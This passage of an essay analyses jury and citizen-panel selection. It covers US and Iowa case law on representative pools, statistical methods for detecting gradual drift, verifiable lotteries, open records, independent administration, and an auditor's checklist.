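In 1993 an all-white jury in Kent County, Michigan, convicted Diapolis Smith, a Black man, of murder. Black people were 7.28% of the county's eligible population and 6% of the pool, an absolute disparity of 1.28 points and a comparative disparity of 18%. The county filled the juries of its local district courts first and sent the remaining jurors to the Circuit Court, which tried felonies. Officials suspected that this order left fewer Black jurors for the Circuit Court because the district court in Grand Rapids, where 85% of the county's Black residents lived, took them first. They reversed the order a month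 after Smith's jury was selected, but the comparative disparity fell only to 15.1%.

In *Berghuis v. Smith* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Smith because he had not proved that the assignment order caused the gap. Ginsburg, by then a justice, wrote the opinion. Smith could, for example, have compared the Black share of the Grand Rapids pools with that of the Circuit Court's pools, but he offered no such evidence.

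Federal law limited the Court to asking whether Michigan's courts had been unreasonable. The Court did not choose among the three measures, rule on Michigan's request for a ten-point minimum, or decide whether a defendant can rely on social and economic causes, such as poverty that makes people more likely to ask for a hardship excuse. It also said it had never clearly established that a claim could rest on practices such as using old addresses or failing to follow up on unanswered letters.

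A rule-setter who wanted fewer poor people on a panel could let the address list go out of date and stop sending reminders, without writing any rule that a court could strike down.

The Iowa Supreme Court went further under the state's constitution in *State v. Lilly* (2019), holding that ordinary management practices can amount to systematic exclusion if a defendant proves that those practices caused the gap. It also lowered the threshold to one standard deviation. A fair draw would fall that far below average about 16% of the time, but the court accepted this risk because the defendant must still prove the cause.

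In *State of Iowa v. Kenneth Lee Lilly* (2022), 14 of the roughly 1,950 people who gave their race on the county's jury questionnaires over five years were Black, when population figures would suggest 50 or more. The true expected number was probably lower, because the county has a state prison whose inmates cannot serve. Lilly argued that voter and driver's licence lists miss poor people, but he had no evidence about who was on the lists and called no expert. The court upheld his conviction.

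The NAACP had asked the court to make the state justify its practices once a defendant proved a gap, but the court declined both times. For a citizen panel, the NAACP's approach seems better because the administrator has the records and can trace a loss much more easily than an outsider.

### Detecting slow change

In the imagined example from earlier, critics start at 50% of the pool and their share falls by one percentage point each year. We now also assume that 480 seats are filled each year, or 40 panels of twelve, and that an auditor can somehow identify the critics.

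| Year | Critics' expected share | Gap from the previous year | Gap between pooled results and the original 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.3 standard deviations | 0.4 standard deviations |
| 2 | 48% | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 46% | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.3 | 2.9 |

Comparing each year with the previous one will rarely reveal the drift, because the expected change is always about a third of a standard deviation. Pooling all the years and comparing them with the original baseline works much better. After four years, critics would have filled about 912 of 1,920 seats instead of 960. The standard deviation is about 22 seats, so this gap of 48 is more than two standard deviations.

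The expected gap reaches two standard deviations in the fourth year, but chance could hide it for longer. The pooled result has about a 57% chance of being past that level in year four and an 83% chance in year five. With 20 panels a year, as in the earlier example, the expected gap would not reach that level until year five. By year four, the chance of a reversal has already fallen by more than a quarter.

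The choice of years can decide the result. In *Moultrie v. Martin* (1982), a defendant wanted to focus on the 1977 grand jury, but the Fourth Circuit insisted on the whole period from 1971 because one year was too small a sample. The Fifth Circuit (2015) describes a Louisiana case in which a defendant offered 19 years of data on how grand jury forepersons were chosen. The state court gave more weight to the last ten years, partly because a 1999 amendment had allowed random selection.

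A court that wants to know whether the current rules work can reasonably start a new baseline after a rule change. An auditor looking for drift should not, because a series of rule changes may be causing the drift, and resetting the baseline each time would hide the total change. The auditor should keep the first baseline permanently and never leave out recent years, an omission that Iowa's court also forbids.

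Testing many groups creates false alarms. If an auditor checks ten unrelated traits a year, even a fair process has about a 21% chance of putting at least one of them two standard deviations too low. It is best to publish the list of traits beforehand and treat a result past two standard deviations as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

A more serious problem is that real records include people's demographics but not their willingness to overturn a ruling. Suppose again that 55% of people under 45 and 45% of older people are critics. If a screening question gradually reduced critics from 50% of the pool to 40%, the under-45 share would fall only from 50% to 49%. That change would probably be too small to detect even with ten years of pooled data.

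To measure opinions directly, an auditor could give the same few practice disputes to everyone in the pool and to a random sample of adults. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of about 4.5 percentage points in the share who would overturn the rulings would reach two standard deviations. People who ignore invitations to serve may also ignore the survey, so the auditor would need to pay or visit them. The individual answers would identify critics, so nobody involved in selection should see them.

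### Protecting the draw and its records

A publicly verifiable lottery lets outsiders check that the organiser drew the panel fairly. The organiser gives everyone in the pool a number and publishes a fingerprint of the list, a short code calculated from the file that would change if anyone altered a name. Later, officials roll dice in public to produce a starting number. A published program, which anyone can rerun, turns that number into a panel. An auditor with access to the confidential list checks that it matches the fingerprint and that the people on it are real.

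This stops an official from making a secret second draw. Suppose an official knew who the critics were and could redraw a panel one time if it had enough of them to overturn a ruling. The chance of a reversal would fall from 39% to 15%, slightly lower than after ten years of drift. The dice and the program cost little, but the organiser must also publish a rule for replacing people who decline, or an official could influence the panel by choosing the replacements. A verifiable draw also doesn't correct a bad list, so Hartford's court could have run one from a list that left out Hartford.

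Open records deal with that problem. Under the U.S. Code, federal jury selection records generally stay confidential until the court refills its master wheel and the earlier jurors have finished serving, but the parties to a case may inspect and copy them to prepare a challenge. In *Test v. United States* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this right to inspect jury lists is unqualified. A defendant therefore doesn't need to show a fault before inspecting the records, which matters because the evidence of one is usually in them.

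Access to records can be expensive. In the 2022 *Lilly* decision, Justice McDonald complained that Iowa's approach had led to months of discovery, costly experts and days of hearings, with no benefit so far. Justice Mansfield replied that lawyers were now collecting better data and testing specific practices. Much of the expense arises because each defendant has to start again. A citizen panel could avoid this by publishing counts for every stage each year and giving a permanent auditor access to the names. It would need such an auditor anyway, because a dispute over a charter may have no defendant with a reason to examine the records.

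### Deciding who runs the selection and changes the rules

An independent administrator makes it harder for a government to do what Charles II's government did with London's sheriffs. The federal jury statute in the U.S. Code (2009) contains a modest version of this idea. Each court must write a selection plan, and a panel mostly of judges from outside that court's leadership must approve the plan and any changes to it. If the court uses a jury commission, its citizen member cannot belong to the same political party as the clerk. But the commission still works under a judge of the court whose juries it selects.

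Appointing a balanced group of selectors does not by itself prevent a skewed panel. In Hidalgo County, three of the five commissioners who chose the list for Partida's grand jury had Spanish surnames, and the judge testified that he tried to appoint more Mexican Americans than members of other groups. Yet during that judge's two and a half years in charge, only 100 of the 220 people called were Mexican American. An administrator with a fixed term and a secure budget can resist pressure better than one a minister can dismiss, but can also become complacent and still needs an auditor.

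Delaying rule changes stops officials from adjusting the rules for a dispute they already see coming. The federal statute instead requires an approved change to take effect within 90 days. That is sensible for a court that needs to repair its jury system, but too short to stop a government from changing the rules for a case it expects next year. A citizen panel's charter could make changes wait until after the next general election. This would also delay useful reforms, so the charter should allow immediate repairs that restore the published rules, such as putting a missing city back on the list. A delay would not stop officials who plan far enough ahead to change the rules earlier.

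A comparison panel shows how a rule change affects decisions. The administrator draws one panel under the new rules and another under the old ones, and both hear the same case. The charter states in advance which panel's decision counts. For Jackson County, the federal court covering the same area provided a rough natural comparison. That court had no general exemption for women, and women were nearly 40% of the jurors who served there.

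Comparison panels can detect only fairly large effects. Suppose each member records a first vote before deliberation. If the new rules reduce the share voting to overturn from 50% to 40%, the expected difference reaches two standard deviations after about 17 pairs of panels, or less than a year at 20 disputes a year. If they reduce it by one point, detecting the difference would take about 20,000 votes from each set of panels. The second panel should therefore follow the original rules instead of last year's, so that the effects of successive small changes add up. Running a second panel roughly doubles the cost of recruiting and briefing, and the administrator has to maintain the old source lists.

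The charter should also bar the reviewed institution from running the selection or judging challenges to it. For an AI legal interpreter, the bar should cover the system, its developer and the officials who configure it. This prevents the interpreter from deciding what counts as a "representative" panel. A human court would most likely decide instead, which gives whoever appoints its judges influence over the panel. This is still better, because the court is not defending its own rulings and its judges eventually leave.

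### When the protected rules are unfair

A designer could prevent most of these abuses by writing the selection rules into the charter and making them nearly impossible to change, but that would also protect any unfairness in the first version. According to a history that Justice Clarence Thomas cited in *Berghuis*, every state limited juries to men in 1791, the year the states ratified the Sixth Amendment. Every state except Vermont also limited them to property owners or taxpayers, three states allowed only white jurors, and Maryland excluded atheists. If the founders had frozen those rules to stop later governments from packing juries, they would have preserved these exclusions.

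Missouri's exemption of women from jury service was in its state constitution. Georgia, New York and Rhode Island had similar exemptions in ordinary statutes and repealed them in 1975, the year of *Taylor v. Louisiana*. Missouri kept its exemption until the U.S. Supreme Court intervened in 1979. Entrenchment may have contributed to the delay, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Tennessee also kept an exemption that was only a statute. The Missouri clause also said that nobody could be disqualified from jury service because of sex, then required courts to excuse any woman who asked. A designer who entrenched the whole clause would have entrenched the exemption along with the protection.

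Entrenching a standard is safer than entrenching a method. The charter could require the pool to match the adult population within published margins, and leave ordinary rules to decide which registers to merge and how many reminders to send. It could also make eligibility easier to widen than to narrow. Under such a rule, a legislature could have admitted women or people without property by a simple majority, but would have needed a larger one to add a competence test. Officials could still widen eligibility selectively to bring in a friendly group, but only until every adult was eligible.

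Even a good standard can become outdated, so the charter could also require a vote on the selection rules every 15 or 20 years. All adults should be able to vote, including those the rules exclude from panels, since a body chosen under the old rules may want to keep them. A hostile government could try to exploit the vote, but the public can watch one scheduled vote more easily than ten years of small administrative changes.

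### A checklist for an auditor

1. Eligibility: count the people each rule excludes as a share of all adults, and use practice cases to test whether they would decide differently.
2. Source list: take a separate sample of residents and check how many people from each group are on the list.
3. Draw: rerun the lottery and count the names by district before and after it.
4. Invitations: count undelivered letters, unanswered letters and excuses by district and group.
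5. Questioning: record how many people each question removed, and whether judges rehabilitated candidates on both sides equally.
6. Strikes or quotas: compare the people whom lawyers struck with those who gave similar answers and stayed. For an assembly, compare the quotas with the version published before invitations went out.
7. Replacements: find out how the organiser recruited each late member.
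8. Size and votes: calculate how often each large group would have enough seats to block a decision.
9. Changes over time: compare the pooled results with the first baseline, and list every rule change since then with its date, author and stated reason.
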